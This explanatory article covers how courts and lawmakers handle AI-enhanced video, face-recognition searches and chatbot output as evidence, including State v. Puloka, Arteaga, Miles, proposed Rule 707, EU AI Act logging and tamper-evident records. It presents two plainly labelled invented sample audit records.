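In *State v. Hayden* (1998), a murder case, a Washington appeals court approved digitally enhanced photographs of bloody handprints on a bed sheet. The fabric made the prints hard to read, so an examiner used software to filter out its pattern and colours. He distinguished this from image restoration, which adds features to fit someone's idea of how the picture should look, and testified that another expert could repeat his work. The court found that the method passed the *Frye* test, named after a 1923 case, which requires general acceptance by the relevant scientific community.

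Connecticut's Supreme Court looked more closely at the operator in *State v. Swinton* (2004). Its test included whether qualified people had operated the equipment and followed proper procedures for entering the information. Prosecutors had used processed pictures to link Alfred Swinton's teeth to a bite mark on a murder victim. The court accepted a photograph with enhanced contrast because the witness who presented it could explain the software, but it rejected overlays of Swinton's teeth made in Photoshop because the dentist who presented them could not explain how the program had produced them.

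The court considered the overlays a harmless error and upheld the conviction. DNA tests later undermined the case, the dentist withdrew his opinion about the bite, and a judge dismissed the charges in 2018. The enhancement may have been sound, but the comparison that relied on it was wrong, as in the Robert Williams search.

### The enhanced video in State v. Puloka

Joshua Puloka shot and killed three people outside a sports bar in Des Moines, Washington, in 2021, and claimed self-defence. A bystander's phone had recorded about ten seconds of blurry video of the shooting, and Puloka's lawyers wanted the jury to see an enhanced version. Their expert, Brian Racherbaeumer, was a filmmaker with no forensic training. He used Topaz Video AI, a program that enlarges and sharpens video with machine learning, and processed the result further in Adobe Premiere Pro. He enhanced seven videos in all,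 according to KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*.

The prosecution's expert, Grant Fredericks, testified that the enhanced video had about 16 times as many pixels as the original. Resch, in *When AI Invents the Pixels*, advises defence lawyers to stress this kind of figure, because it means the software created about 15 pixels for each one the camera recorded. But the figure alone proves little, because any program, including the older methods that forensic examiners accept, multiplies the pixels by 16 when it makes a picture four times as wide and as high.

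The way the software calculates the new values matters. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have brightness values of 100 and 140. Bilinear interpolation, an older method, gives a new pixel halfway between them a value of 120, and any examiner who applies the formula will get the same number. A machine-learning model might give it a value of 70, because similar patches in its training videos often contained a dark edge. An examiner would need the same model and settings to check that value, and still could not tell whether the edge was real.

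Fredericks also testified that the software had changed the shapes and colours of objects and removed information that forensic analysts use. Racherbaeumer did not know which videos the model had been trained on or whether it used generative AI. He agreed that its algorithms were "opaque and proprietary", according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*.

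Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video in March 2024. He treated AI enhancement as a novel technique, so under *Frye* the defence had to show that the relevant community accepted it. He defined that community as forensic video analysts, not film-makers, who use such tools routinely. The analysts had neither reviewed nor accepted the tool and could not reproduce its results. CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka* reports that he cited guidance from SWGDE, the digital evidence group, which warns that the steps of machine-learning enlargement can be hard to identify and repeat.

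McCullough also found that the video "does not show with integrity what actually happened" and could mislead the jury. Nobody could reliably tell which details came from the camera, so he did not need to find that the video showed a false event, such as a gun in the wrong hand. The jury saw the original recording and convicted Puloka in May 2024. He was sentenced to life without parole.

Resch knew of no published American decision that had approved generative enhancement of trial video. But *Puloka* is a trial-court ruling, so it does not bind other judges, and it does not cover searches. If police enhanced a still with Topaz, ran a search with it and kept the search out of the trial, they would never have to satisfy *Frye*.

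When the other side offers an enhanced video, Resch suggests asking for the software version, the settings and any activity logs. He would also ask whether the operator tried different settings and why they chose this result. The answer could expose an operator who made ten versions and kept the most helpful one. If police overwrote the original, Resch would argue that they had destroyed evidence.

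### Two searches in State v. Arteaga

New Jersey's courts have gone furthest in specifying what a defendant may learn about a face search. In November 2019, a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, hit an employee with a pistol and escaped with $8,950. Detectives took a still from security video and sent it to a state intelligence centre. An investigator there found no match but offered to search again with a better picture.

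The detectives instead sent all their raw footage to the New York Police Department. A detective in its face search unit chose his own still from it and offered Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two shop employees then picked Arteaga from photo lineups. The New York still may have been better, but the gallery, software and examiner may also have been different. Searching the New York gallery with New Jersey's still would help show which of these differences mattered.

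Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items. The sixth was the original probe image sent to the New York unit. The seventh was every edited copy submitted to the software, with a list of the changes and a note of "which edited copy produced the candidate list that the defendant was in". This covers edited copies that failed to produce Arteaga's name, so it would reveal repeated attempts by the New York unit. The two requests would not necessarily cover the still that had failed in New Jersey, because the request for the original named only the New York unit.

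The prosecution supplied the candidate lists and matching photographs but refused to supply the other 11 items. The trial judge agreed with the refusal. She reasoned that the New York police were a separate agency and that the search had only produced a photograph that looked like the robber. In her view, the witnesses' identifications, not the search, had justified the arrest.

In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), three judges of the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision and ordered the prosecution to provide all 11 items. They treated the New York unit as part of the prosecution team because it had searched at New Jersey's request. They recognised that a lineup built around a mistaken match would give the witness "no actual perpetrator to choose". They also cited Garvie's report on the New York edits and noted that editing a probe image may affect the accuracy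 of a search.

The prosecution had argued that the value of the missing material to the defence was speculative. The judges replied that nobody could know its value without seeing it. That reasoning is particularly strong for edited pictures, because a defendant cannot show that an edit misled the software without first learning what the edit was. But the judges still allowed the jury to hear the two employees' identifications, which Arteaga could use the search to attack at trial.

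### What State v. Miles changed

Lawyers for Tybear Miles, the defendant in the Jersey City murder case, soon copied the 13 items listed in *Arteaga* word for word, and a judge ordered the prosecution to produce them all. On 24 June 2026, New Jersey's Supreme Court unanimously rejected using the list as a checklist and favoured deciding each case on its facts. Writing for the court, Fasciale nevertheless described basic information about the tools and their use as the minimum for a fair trial in most cases.

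| Material | *Arteaga* (2023) | *Miles* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, maker and version of the software | Must disclose | Must disclose |
| Original probe image | Must disclose | Must disclose |
| Edited copies of the probe image | Must disclose | Must disclose |
| Candidate list and matched photograph | Prosecution had supplied them | Prosecution had partly supplied them |
| Examiner's report, notes and training | Must disclose | Must disclose |
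| Error rates | Must disclose, with the method of calculation | Must disclose key measures, including public documents |
| Source code | Must disclose | Only if the defence later shows a need |

The prosecution had to disclose any edited copies, even though nobody had shown that police made any. Fasciale reasoned that details of the search could help Miles challenge the witnesses who recognised him, criticise the investigation, or point to another suspect. The last is a real possibility because one of the two searches ranked seven candidates above him, although the other put his photographs in the first five places.

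The court decided what Miles should receive and left room for exceptions, though prosecutors will now find it hard to justify withholding a probe image. EPIC, a privacy group that supported Miles, describes the ruling a little more broadly in *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026), as a duty to disclose any use of face recognition in criminal cases.

For source code, the court used a procedure from *State v. Pickett*, a 2021 case about DNA software. The party that wants to keep information secret must first show good cause. The defendant must then show a "particularized need", for instance by having an expert explain why the material matters. The judge also considers how specific the request is and whether a protective order, which limits who may see the material, would be enough. Arteaga had an expert's declaration, but Miles's lawyer told the court he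 did not know whether the source code would help.

This compromise protects vendors without hiding an examiner's Photoshop edits, such as a crop, because those edits are not the vendor's trade secrets. Automatic changes inside the search software, which King could not rule out in the Williams search, are harder to classify. A vendor could argue that the details of those changes are proprietary, and a New Jersey defendant would then have to show a need for them.

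Miles may also find that some of the material no longer exists. The state police found no record of a request, but they may have checked only their own system. The police report names a regional module serving New Jersey and New York. The public defender's office told the court it was "very unclear" where the search results had come from.

According to the State of New Jersey's *Appellant's Response to Amicus Brief* (2026), the submitted photograph appears at the top of each page of the candidate list. Comparing those pages could reveal a different crop, but a small printed picture can't show every edit. If the prosecution cannot produce something the court has ordered, the trial judge will decide on a remedy. *Miles* requires the prosecution to disclose records but does not specify which records police must create. The disclosure also comes after charges, too late for a judge deciding whether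 to approve an arrest, as in *Osorio v. Kilmer*.

### The forgotten prompt in Matter of Weber

In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 dispute over a New York family trust, an expert used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to check his calculation of the money the trust had lost. He could not remember his prompt, say what sources Copilot had used, or explain how it worked.

Judge Jonathan Schopf tried Copilot himself, asking it on three court computers what $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021. It gave $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. The highest and lowest answers differ by only about 0.3%, but Schopf was troubled that they differed at all. He found no evidence that Copilot was reliable and did not trust the expert's calculation, which also had other faults.

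Schopf had to make up his own prompt, so his test cannot show how much the expert's answer would have varied. If he had known the original prompt, he could have run it many times to see whether the expert's figure came up again. He ruled that lawyers who want to use AI-generated evidence in his court must disclose beforehand that AI generated it, and that the court should hold a *Frye* hearing on the evidence.

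An input can be recorded and still be poorly chosen. A memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to federal evidence law, describes *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a patent case in Delaware in which an expert used an AI tool to estimate the importance of patents. He understood how the tool calculated its scores, but he gave all its input factors equal weight without explaining why. The judge excluded his testimony. The other side could challenge the weights because it knew what they were.

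### Lawyers' prompts

Lawyers can often keep their own prompts secret because American courts protect "work product", the material lawyers prepare for a case, so that one side cannot simply take the other's thinking. The protection is strongest for documents that reveal a lawyer's opinions or strategy. It is separate from attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications between lawyers and clients.

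In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, novelists suing OpenAI for copyright infringement attached ChatGPT's summaries of their books to their complaint. OpenAI wanted the prompts behind the summaries and the results of any tests that had failed to support the claim. A magistrate judge in California ordered the novelists to disclose both. In August 2024, District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overruled most of that order. She held that the prompts reflected the lawyers' thinking about how to question ChatGPT, and that the novelists had to disclose only the prompts and settings behind the examples in their complaint.

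If lawyers try 100 prompts and attach only the three results that help their case, they may therefore be allowed to withhold the other 97 prompts from the other side. This did limited harm in *Tremblay* because OpenAI had the model and could run as many tests as it liked. An opponent without access to the same version of the model would be much worse off.

In February 2026, two federal courts decided whether people who had used chatbots without instructions from a lawyer could keep that material from the opposing side. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that a businessman facing fraud charges could not keep his exchanges with Claude from prosecutors, because Claude was not his lawyer, its terms did not promise confidentiality, and his lawyers had not asked him to use it. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a plaintiff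 who had no lawyer. The judge treated ChatGPT as a tool, so using it did not give the material to an opponent.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because a person who sues without a lawyer does a lawyer's work, and the federal civil rules protect material a party prepares for a case. But both are trial-level rulings, and other judges may disagree with either.

An expert who will testify has less protection than a lawyer. In federal civil cases, an expert hired to testify must submit a report that includes the facts or data they considered in forming their opinion. That requirement arguably covers the documents and figures the expert gave a chatbot, and perhaps the prompt. A lawyer can often withhold a prompt that a testifying expert might have to reveal, even if both prompts produced the same misleading answer.

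### Proposed Rule 707

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires an expert's testimony to rest on enough facts and on reliable methods. A party might avoid that test by offering an AI system's output without an expert. The Advisory Committee's example is a witness who "pressed the button" on face recognition software and doesn't know how it works. In May 2025 the committee voted 8 to 1 to seek public comment on a new Rule 707, which would apply the same standards to machine output. The Justice Department cast the dissenting vote, according to Proskauer, a law firm.

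More than 70 written comments followed. Critics thought that "machine-generated" evidence could include routine material such as location data. The Justice Department considered existing rules adequate, while the American Civil Liberties Union argued that prosecutors were already presenting AI evidence without experts. The committee responded with a draft limited to AI. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system had reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

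In the explanatory note in its 2026 report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules asks judges to consider whether "the inputs into the process are sufficient" to ensure a valid output. Its example concerns training data, not the picture or prompt that an operator submits. A judge could easily apply the sentence to an edited probe image, but the note does not mention editing. A more useful item covers "what records the system keeps, what is deleted", and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output. The committee also asks whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, which would be hard to show for a heavily edited picture.

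Even if Rule 707 had been in force, it would not have helped Arteaga or Miles. Federal evidence rules do not govern New Jersey's courts, and prosecutors did not plan to offer either face search as evidence. The rule also would not help a defendant in a federal case if prosecutors used a search without offering it as evidence.

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to put the new draft out for comment yet. Its parent committee agreed in June, so the rule went back for more study. The Advisory Committee scheduled a symposium with outside experts for October, and Govly (2026), a site for government notices, lists the committee's meeting for 15 October in Boston. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from a group concerned with civil litigation rules, proposed discussing whether lawyers can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to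 cross-examine.

Officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c), on deepfakes, in reserve. Under that draft, a party who claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item must first offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. The side offering the item must then show that it is more likely than not authentic. The first step prevents lawyers from calling every video fake, but it would be difficult for someone who has only an enhanced copy, because the copy may give no sign that software drew half of a face.

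The committee saw little urgency, partly because only 15 judges in a survey reported dealing with deepfake issues. Judges could not have reported fakes that nobody noticed. OpenAI and Meta have since warned that deepfakes could cause problems in American courts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

### What a biometric log must contain in the EU

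The European Union's AI Act is more specific about records. It classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, which covers police searches for an unknown person's face. Article 12 requires every high-risk system to be able to record events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the log must include at least four things:

- the start and end of each use
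- "the reference database against which input data has been checked by the system"
- "the input data for which the search has led to a match"
- "the identification of the natural persons involved in the verification of the results"

In a hypothetical example of what this covers, an examiner searches with a cropped still and then with a brightened version, and the system returns nobody either time. The examiner then tries a third version, with a chin taken from another photograph, and the system returns a candidate whom two colleagues confirm.

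| Information about the case | Does Article 12 require it in the log? |
|---|---|
| Times of all three searches | Yes |
| Gallery for each search | Yes |
| Third picture, with the borrowed chin | Yes |
| Names of the two colleagues | Yes |
| First and second pictures | No |
| Original still | No, unless the examiner also searched with it and got a match |
| List of edits | No |

An auditor could see that there were three searches and that only the last produced a match, which is more than many American defendants learn. But the auditor would not know that the chin came from another face, because the Act defines input data as the data that a system receives or acquires. If an examiner edits a picture in Photoshop before searching, the edited version is the input, and the search system cannot record the edits.

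The Act also does not define "match". On a system like Michigan's, which returns hundreds of candidates for every picture it accepts, every search arguably leads to a match, so the log would include all three pictures. If a match means a candidate whom a person has confirmed, the log would omit most pictures. A provider could avoid this ambiguity by recording every input, since Article 12 sets a minimum.

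Article 26, which covers deployers, fills part of the gap. When police search recorded material, they must document each use of the system in the relevant police file. Market surveillance and data protection authorities can request that documentation, though police may leave out sensitive operational data. "Each use" should include unsuccessful searches, but the article doesn't require the file to include the picture or its edits. It also gives the defendant no direct right to the file, so access depends on national criminal procedure.

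Article 26 also requires deployers who control the input data to ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A regulator could argue that a photo of a face with another person's chin edited in fails this test, but would need evidence of where the chin came from to prove it.

Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That is short for criminal cases. Police ran the Miles search in June 2021, and the court ruled on disclosure five years later. A police force that deleted its logs after six months could meet the Act's minimum and have no logs left to give the defence, unless national law required it to keep evidence longer.

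These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for this group of high-risk systems. Systems already in use by then generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A European police force using an older system may therefore have several years before the logging duty applies.

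High-risk systems that use language models must also log events, but Article 12's list of minimum log contents applies only to remote biometric identification. An agency that used a model to assess claims for public benefits would need logs that help trace risks and monitor the system. The article does not expressly require the agency to store each prompt, the documents it cut, or the original wording of any question the software rewrote.

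### American laws on search records

Some American states already regulate these records. Virginia's law on local police, in force since 2022, requires agencies to keep records good enough for discovery and for audits of their own policies. Agencies must keep a complete history of each user's queries and count the total queries, the queries that returned a list of possible candidates, and the times an examiner offered an investigative lead.

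Virginia's list covers unsuccessful searches more clearly than the EU's. If an examiner ran ten queries in half an hour and then reported one lead, the history should include all ten, which would be a good reason to ask whether the examiner had kept editing the picture. But the law does not specify whether a query's history must include the submitted image, and if an agency stored only times and usernames, an auditor could not tell from the history whether the picture had changed between queries.

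A Washington State law, in force since 2021, prohibits police from substantively manipulating an image for a face search in a way inconsistent with the provider's "intended use and training". It also requires agencies to keep records for auditing and to disclose their use of face recognition to defendants before trial.

The ban probably rules out pasting a stranger's lips into a photo, but police could defend a sketch search if the vendor advertised its software for sketches, as Cognitec once did. The law also does not define "substantively", so an examiner who mirrors half a face might argue that the edit is minor. A defendant would need the original and edited pictures to dispute that, and the law does not expressly require police to keep both.

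Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, bars police from using a face search as the only basis for probable cause, the level of evidence needed for an arrest. It also requires prosecutors to disclose the use of face recognition to the defence. Like Washington's notice requirement, this informs defendants that a search took place, so they can ask about the picture used in it.

California has a comparable law for text. Since January 2026, police who use AI to write a report must keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report. They must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video or audio the report drew on. A defence lawyer could compare the draft with the recording and with the officer's final version. The law does not require the audit trail to include the instructions given to the model, so a prompt that told it to emphasise the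 suspect's aggression could go unrecorded.

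## What a record must hold for an intervention to be checked

Most laws on search records let police decide how much detail to keep. Forensic examiners already have a routine for digital evidence, called the chain of custody, that covers part of what an outsider would need to check an intervention. An officer who collects a security video write-protects the original, puts it in an evidence store and gives examiners a working copy. The officer also computes a hash of the original. A log records who handles either file, when, and what they do.

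A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Anyone who runs the same program on an identical file gets the same string, but even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

If a defence expert hashes the stored video two years later and gets the original hash, the video is almost certainly the file the officer collected, but the match does not show what happened to the copies.

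### What custody of the file misses

Suppose an examiner takes a still from the working copy, brightens it, pastes in another man's closed lips and runs a search with the result. The original's hash still matches, and every entry in its custody log is true. But the edited picture has an unrelated hash, so nobody could work out from the two hashes what the examiner changed.

New York's police did not fully record how they edited images for face searches, according to the NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022). The POST Act is a city law that makes the police publish policies for their surveillance tools. The NYPD's face search unit kept the original probe images, the altered versions it searched with and its reports to detectives. It did not log the individual edits or note at what point in the editing it ran each search. Staff edited some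 pictures in Microsoft Paint. They also used Photoshop, which can log each edit, but they did not use that log or know how much detail it held.

The unit searched through a portal belonging to HIDTA, a federal anti-drug programme, and HIDTA held other details of each round of searches, including the likelihood the software assigned to each match. The inspectors concluded that without a log of edits, the record of how staff altered the pictures was lost, "foreclosing review".

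That conclusion is a little too strong. An auditor with both pictures could overlay them and would probably spot the borrowed lips, but could not learn where the lips came from or how many searches had failed before one succeeded.

The inspectors recommended written rules for editing and periodic audits of face searches. Daily Dot reported that the NYPD rejected 14 of their 15 recommendations, including two on how it used and audited face recognition. City law has since required staff to describe and date each edit. In August 2025, just before that law took effect, the Legal Aid Society asked the city's police inspector general to investigate alleged breaches of the department's own rules, in *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025).

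The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Policy* (2026) comes closer to what an auditor needs. It requires analysts to edit a copy of the image, save it separately, and document what they changed, with the date and time. The system logs each query under the user's name. An entry such as "brightened, 10:11" would appear to satisfy the main rule on edits, but an auditor could not reproduce the edited image without knowing how much it was brightened.

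### Working backwards from replay

The record should let an outsider repeat what the operator did and see whether the result recurs. If the operator made edits g to an input x and the system f then produced the output f(g(x)), the outsider needs x, g, f and the original output for comparison. An outsider needs each item in the table for some part of checking the intervention.

| Item in the record | What an outsider could not do without it |
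|---|---|
| Original input | See what the operator removed or added |
| Every version submitted | Repeat the searches or queries that took place |
| Edits in order, with settings | Remake a version, or find the edit that changed the result |
| Versions of the software, model and gallery, with any threshold | Tell the effect of an edit from the effect of an update |
| Full assembled prompt | Find instructions, retrieved text or cuts that the user never saw |
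| Sampling settings, such as temperature | Judge whether a different answer is due to chance |
| All attempts, including failures | Estimate the chance of a false result from the whole procedure |
| Full output | Compare more than the candidate or sentence that the operator chose |
| Operator and reason | Ask the person about it, or check the purpose against the case file |

The order of the edits matters because many of them lose information. If a pixel has a brightness of 220 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, brightening it by 60 and then darkening it by 60 leaves it at 195, because the first step caps it at 255. Darkening it first and then brightening it returns it to 220.

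The two searches in *Miles* show why the record must also identify the system used. According to the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender, the search that ranked Miles eighth used NEC's engine, and the one that returned five pictures of him used Rank One's. The choice of engine may well explain the difference. To test that, Miles's expert would need the version of each engine and the picture each one received.

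### Two sample records

This invented record describes a face search in which the examiner tried three versions of a picture.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and purpose | Robbery 26-0148, to identify the man at the till |
| Operator | Examiner 417, 3 March 2026 |
| Original | Frame 2,211 of video CAM2, 1920 by 1080 pixels |
| Reason for choosing this frame | The only one in which both eyes are visible |
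| Version A | Original cropped to 296 by 364 pixels, with the top left corner at (812, 240) |
| Version B | Version A rotated 6.5 degrees clockwise with bicubic interpolation, then brightened by 25 |
| Version C | Version B with the left half of the face mirrored onto the right |
| Systems | Photo editor 25.1, search engine 7.3, face model 12 |
| Gallery and threshold | 4,912,330 photographs as of 2 March, threshold 0.60 |
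| 10:04, search with Version A | No candidates |
| 10:11, search with Version B | No candidates |
| 10:26, search with Version C | Two candidates, with scores of 0.66 and 0.61 and their gallery numbers |
| Decision | Examiner 417 compared both with the original and chose the first. Examiner 382, who did not know this, chose neither |
| Attached files | The original, all three versions and the full results, each with its hash |

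A detective who received only the lead would learn that the software had found a man with a score of 0.66. From the record, the detective would also learn that the software found him only after an examiner had created half of the face by mirroring the other half, and that a second examiner disagreed. A defence expert could also use the engine to compare Version B with the man's photograph. A score of 0.58 would mean that the mirroring had decided a close result, while a score of 0.20 would mean that most of the resemblance had come from the edit.

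The language model record, also invented, concerns an agency that screens contracts much as DOGE did.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and purpose | Contract 0417, to recommend keeping or cancelling it |
| Operator | Analyst 22, with screening script 3.2 |
| Original | PDF of 41 pages, or 102,400 characters once converted to text |
| Edits | Converter 2.8 extracted the text, then the script kept the first 10,000 characters and dropped 92,400 |
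| Assembled prompt | The complete text of each call as sent, about 2,900 tokens |
| Model | The provider's name and the model's dated version |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, no fixed random seed, answers limited to 300 tokens |
| 14:02, instructions 13 | "Keep", with the full answer |
| 14:05, instructions 13 | No answer, because the call timed out |
| 14:31, instructions 14 | "Cancel", with the full answer |
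| Reason for new instructions | "Version 13 flagged too few contracts" |
| Decision | Analyst 22 accepted the 14:31 answer |

A random seed is a starting number that lets software repeat the same random draws. Without one, the contractor could not expect to reproduce the 14:31 answer word for word. But the contractor could run each set of instructions 100 times on the shortened text and 100 times on the whole contract. Comparing the results would separate the effects of the new wording, the missing pages and chance. For a chatbot, the record would also need the user's original question, any rewritten version and the retrieved passages.

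### Letting the system write the record

An operator who keeps the record by hand may forget a failed search, or leave it out because it looks bad. The expert in *Matter of Weber*, for example, could not recall his own prompt. A search system can prevent these omissions by saving every picture it receives, with the time, the account and the settings, before it returns any results.

The best place to record a language model's prompt is the last step before the deployer's software sends it. A prompt rebuilt later from the stored template and the user's question would be missing any text that other code added before sending. xAI blamed code of that kind for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. The provider of a hosted model may also add instructions after the prompt arrives, and only the provider can record those.

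In face searches, automatic capture still misses edits made in Photoshop before the picture is uploaded. A police force could record most of these edits by allowing editing only inside the search tool. New York's portal already had editing functions in 2022, though staff also edited pictures before uploading them. Alternatively, the tool could require the original with every picture, compare the two, and flag differences beyond cropping, rotation and brightness. To stop an examiner from passing off an edited picture as the original, the tool could check the submitted original's hash against the one in the evidence store.

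Where the record is kept also matters. After the appeal in *Arteaga*, prosecutors told the court that they could not obtain the material the judges had ordered them to disclose, according to the public defender's brief. Arteaga then pleaded guilty in return for a sentence he had almost finished serving. A police force that searches through another agency's portal should arrange to receive the full record of each search at the time of the search.

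### Showing that nobody changed the log

Somebody with access to a log could delete the two failed searches in the first sample record. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. The software stores a hash with each entry and computes it from that entry and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), record_i)

Here H is the hash function, record_i is the i-th entry and h_0 is any agreed starting value. Suppose the three searches are records 1 to 3. If somebody changes "no candidates" in record 1, its hash no longer matches h_1. Correcting h_1 makes h_2 wrong, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting record 2 also breaks the chain, because the software computed h_3 from h_2, and using h_1 instead gives a different result.

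An administrator who controls the whole log could still change an entry and recompute every hash that follows. The usual defence is to send the latest hash to an outsider, such as a court or an inspector, every evening. A SHA-256 hash is only 64 characters long and reveals nothing about the searches. To hide a change to entries already covered by that hash, the administrator would need a different set of entries that ends in the same hash, and nobody has ever found two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

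A hash chain cannot reveal an entry that was false when it was written, or a search that nobody logged. If an examiner borrows a colleague's account on an unlogged system, tries five edits there and logs only the sixth, every hash will still be correct. Auditors need a separate count to detect the missing searches. If the vendor's records show twelve searches in a week and the police log has nine, they know that three are missing.

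### Signed histories and proofs about edits

C2PA, a standard from an industry coalition, attaches a picture's history to the picture itself. A camera or editing program adds a manifest, a signed block of statements about who or what made the picture, when, and whether anyone has edited it. The manifest includes a hash of the picture. If someone later edits the picture, another program that supports the standard can add a manifest that lists its edits and refers to the earlier one. A reader's software checks the signatures and recomputes the hash to see whether it matches.

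This suits a record of edits because the program writes the history while the operator works. But a program can list an edit by type, such as a colour adjustment, without the settings needed to repeat it. The protection is also narrower than some promotional material suggests. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) finds only two security claims in the specification: software can detect tampering with the credentials, and it can detect changes to certain parts of the file, which exclude a set of bits called the exclusion range.

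As *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains, a valid signature shows that nobody has changed the statements in a manifest since the holder of a particular key signed them. The statements can still be false. An attacker can replace a manifest with a new one that contains different statements. Checking whose key signed the new manifest should expose an outsider, but it would not expose an examiner who signed a false description of an edit.

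Police would run into practical limits more often than news photographers do. Many manufacturers build C2PA into their high-end cameras, according to *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), but a shop's old security camera lacks it. A screenshot does not carry over the original picture's manifest. Converting a file to another format makes the hash fail even though the picture looks the same, and examiners often have to convert security video before they can open it. Police could sign each file when they collect it, which would cover every later step but not what the shop's staff did beforehand.

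Signed originals also make it possible to check edits with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data. For a picture, the statement could be that the prover has an original with a valid signature, and that certain permitted edits turn it into the published picture. Police could publish a cropped picture of a suspect and prove that they had only cropped it, without revealing the other people in the original.

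Producing these proofs takes time but is no longer impractical. In 2024 Trisha Datta, Binyi Chen and Dan Boneh tested their system, VerITAS, on pictures of about 30 megapixels. Generating a proof took just over 13 minutes and cost $0.54 if a weak device such as a camera had signed the original, or just over three minutes and $0.13 if the signer had more computing power. Checking a proof took less than a second. A 1920 by 1080 still has about a fifteenth as many pixels, so the slower method might take about a minute if the time falls in proportion. Newer systems may be faster.

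*Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* applies the idea to the statements in a C2PA manifest. Its method can prove that someone took a picture within a given distance of a public landmark without revealing the exact coordinates. It can also check a face descriptor taken from an image against a registered one that stays hidden.

Zero-knowledge proofs don't help when the original is unsigned. Somebody also has to decide which edits to permit, and if the list includes generative restoration, a proof would be valid even for a face with an invented chin. In a criminal case, a judge can let the defence's expert see the original under a protective order, which is cheaper and allows the expert to judge the edit itself. The proofs therefore seem more useful for pictures that police publish than for records they disclose in court.

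### Logging standards in 2026

Two standards could eventually make AI logs more uniform. The international one is ISO/IEC 24970. Voting on a draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), closed in February 2026. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reports that the standard had reached the final draft stage by June but was not finished. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a page by the German standards body DIN, still lists it as a project.

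The 2025 draft allows logs to contain nearly everything in the two sample records, including inputs, outputs, decisions and notes that people add by hand. Events that can trigger an entry include users' requests and their outcomes. But organisations choose which events to log according to risk, so one that considered prompt rewriting low-risk might not log it. According to the introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

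The European companion, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, reached the public enquiry stage in May 2026. It is meant to support the logging duties in the EU's AI Act and has a section on the extra records for remote biometric identification. Publication is planned for May 2027, about six months before the logging duties are due to apply.

The CEN draft defines traceability under the Act as being able to reconstruct enough from the automatic logs to verify that a system was operating as the version on the market and within its intended purpose. This requires less than replay. The search engine in the first sample record worked as its maker intended on all three pictures, so a log could meet this requirement without showing that half a face was a mirror image.

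The best-known open convention for recording prompts comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software. It gives standard names to the fields recorded about a model call, such as the model requested, the model that produced the response, the temperature, the system instructions, and the input and output messages. Recording the message text is optional and off by default, partly because it may be private, so a deployer who kept the defaults would have a record of the temperature but not of the prompt. In late 2025 the project still labelled these conventions as in development.

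### Private material and cost

A complete record contains private information that should not circulate. The original image may show bystanders, the candidate list names people who merely resemble the suspect, and chatbot users type in details of their illnesses and debts. Someone who objects to police face searches could reasonably ask why auditing those searches should involve storing more faces.

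Keeping the log separate from the material removes much of the risk. The log can hold times, settings, hashes and gallery numbers, while the pictures and prompts stay in an encrypted store that only an auditor or a court can access. When the deployer deletes a picture on schedule, its hash stays in the log, so the chain remains intact.

A bare hash can still reveal a short text. If everything in a prompt is known except a phone number with ten million possible values, a laptop can hash all ten million versions and find the match within a minute. An operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it, and deleting that number along with the text.

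Deleting a record also makes replay impossible, so the retention schedule matters. Indiana's policy requires staff to immediately purge anyone "confirmed to be innocent" from the system. That protects people in a database of suspects, but if staff applied it to search records, they would destroy the evidence of a false match when the wrongly accused person needed it. The policy does allow staff to keep search results in an audit log, which may avoid the problem. CEN's draft has a better rule for irreversible harm, which requires logs to be kept until people can identify the harm and attribute it.

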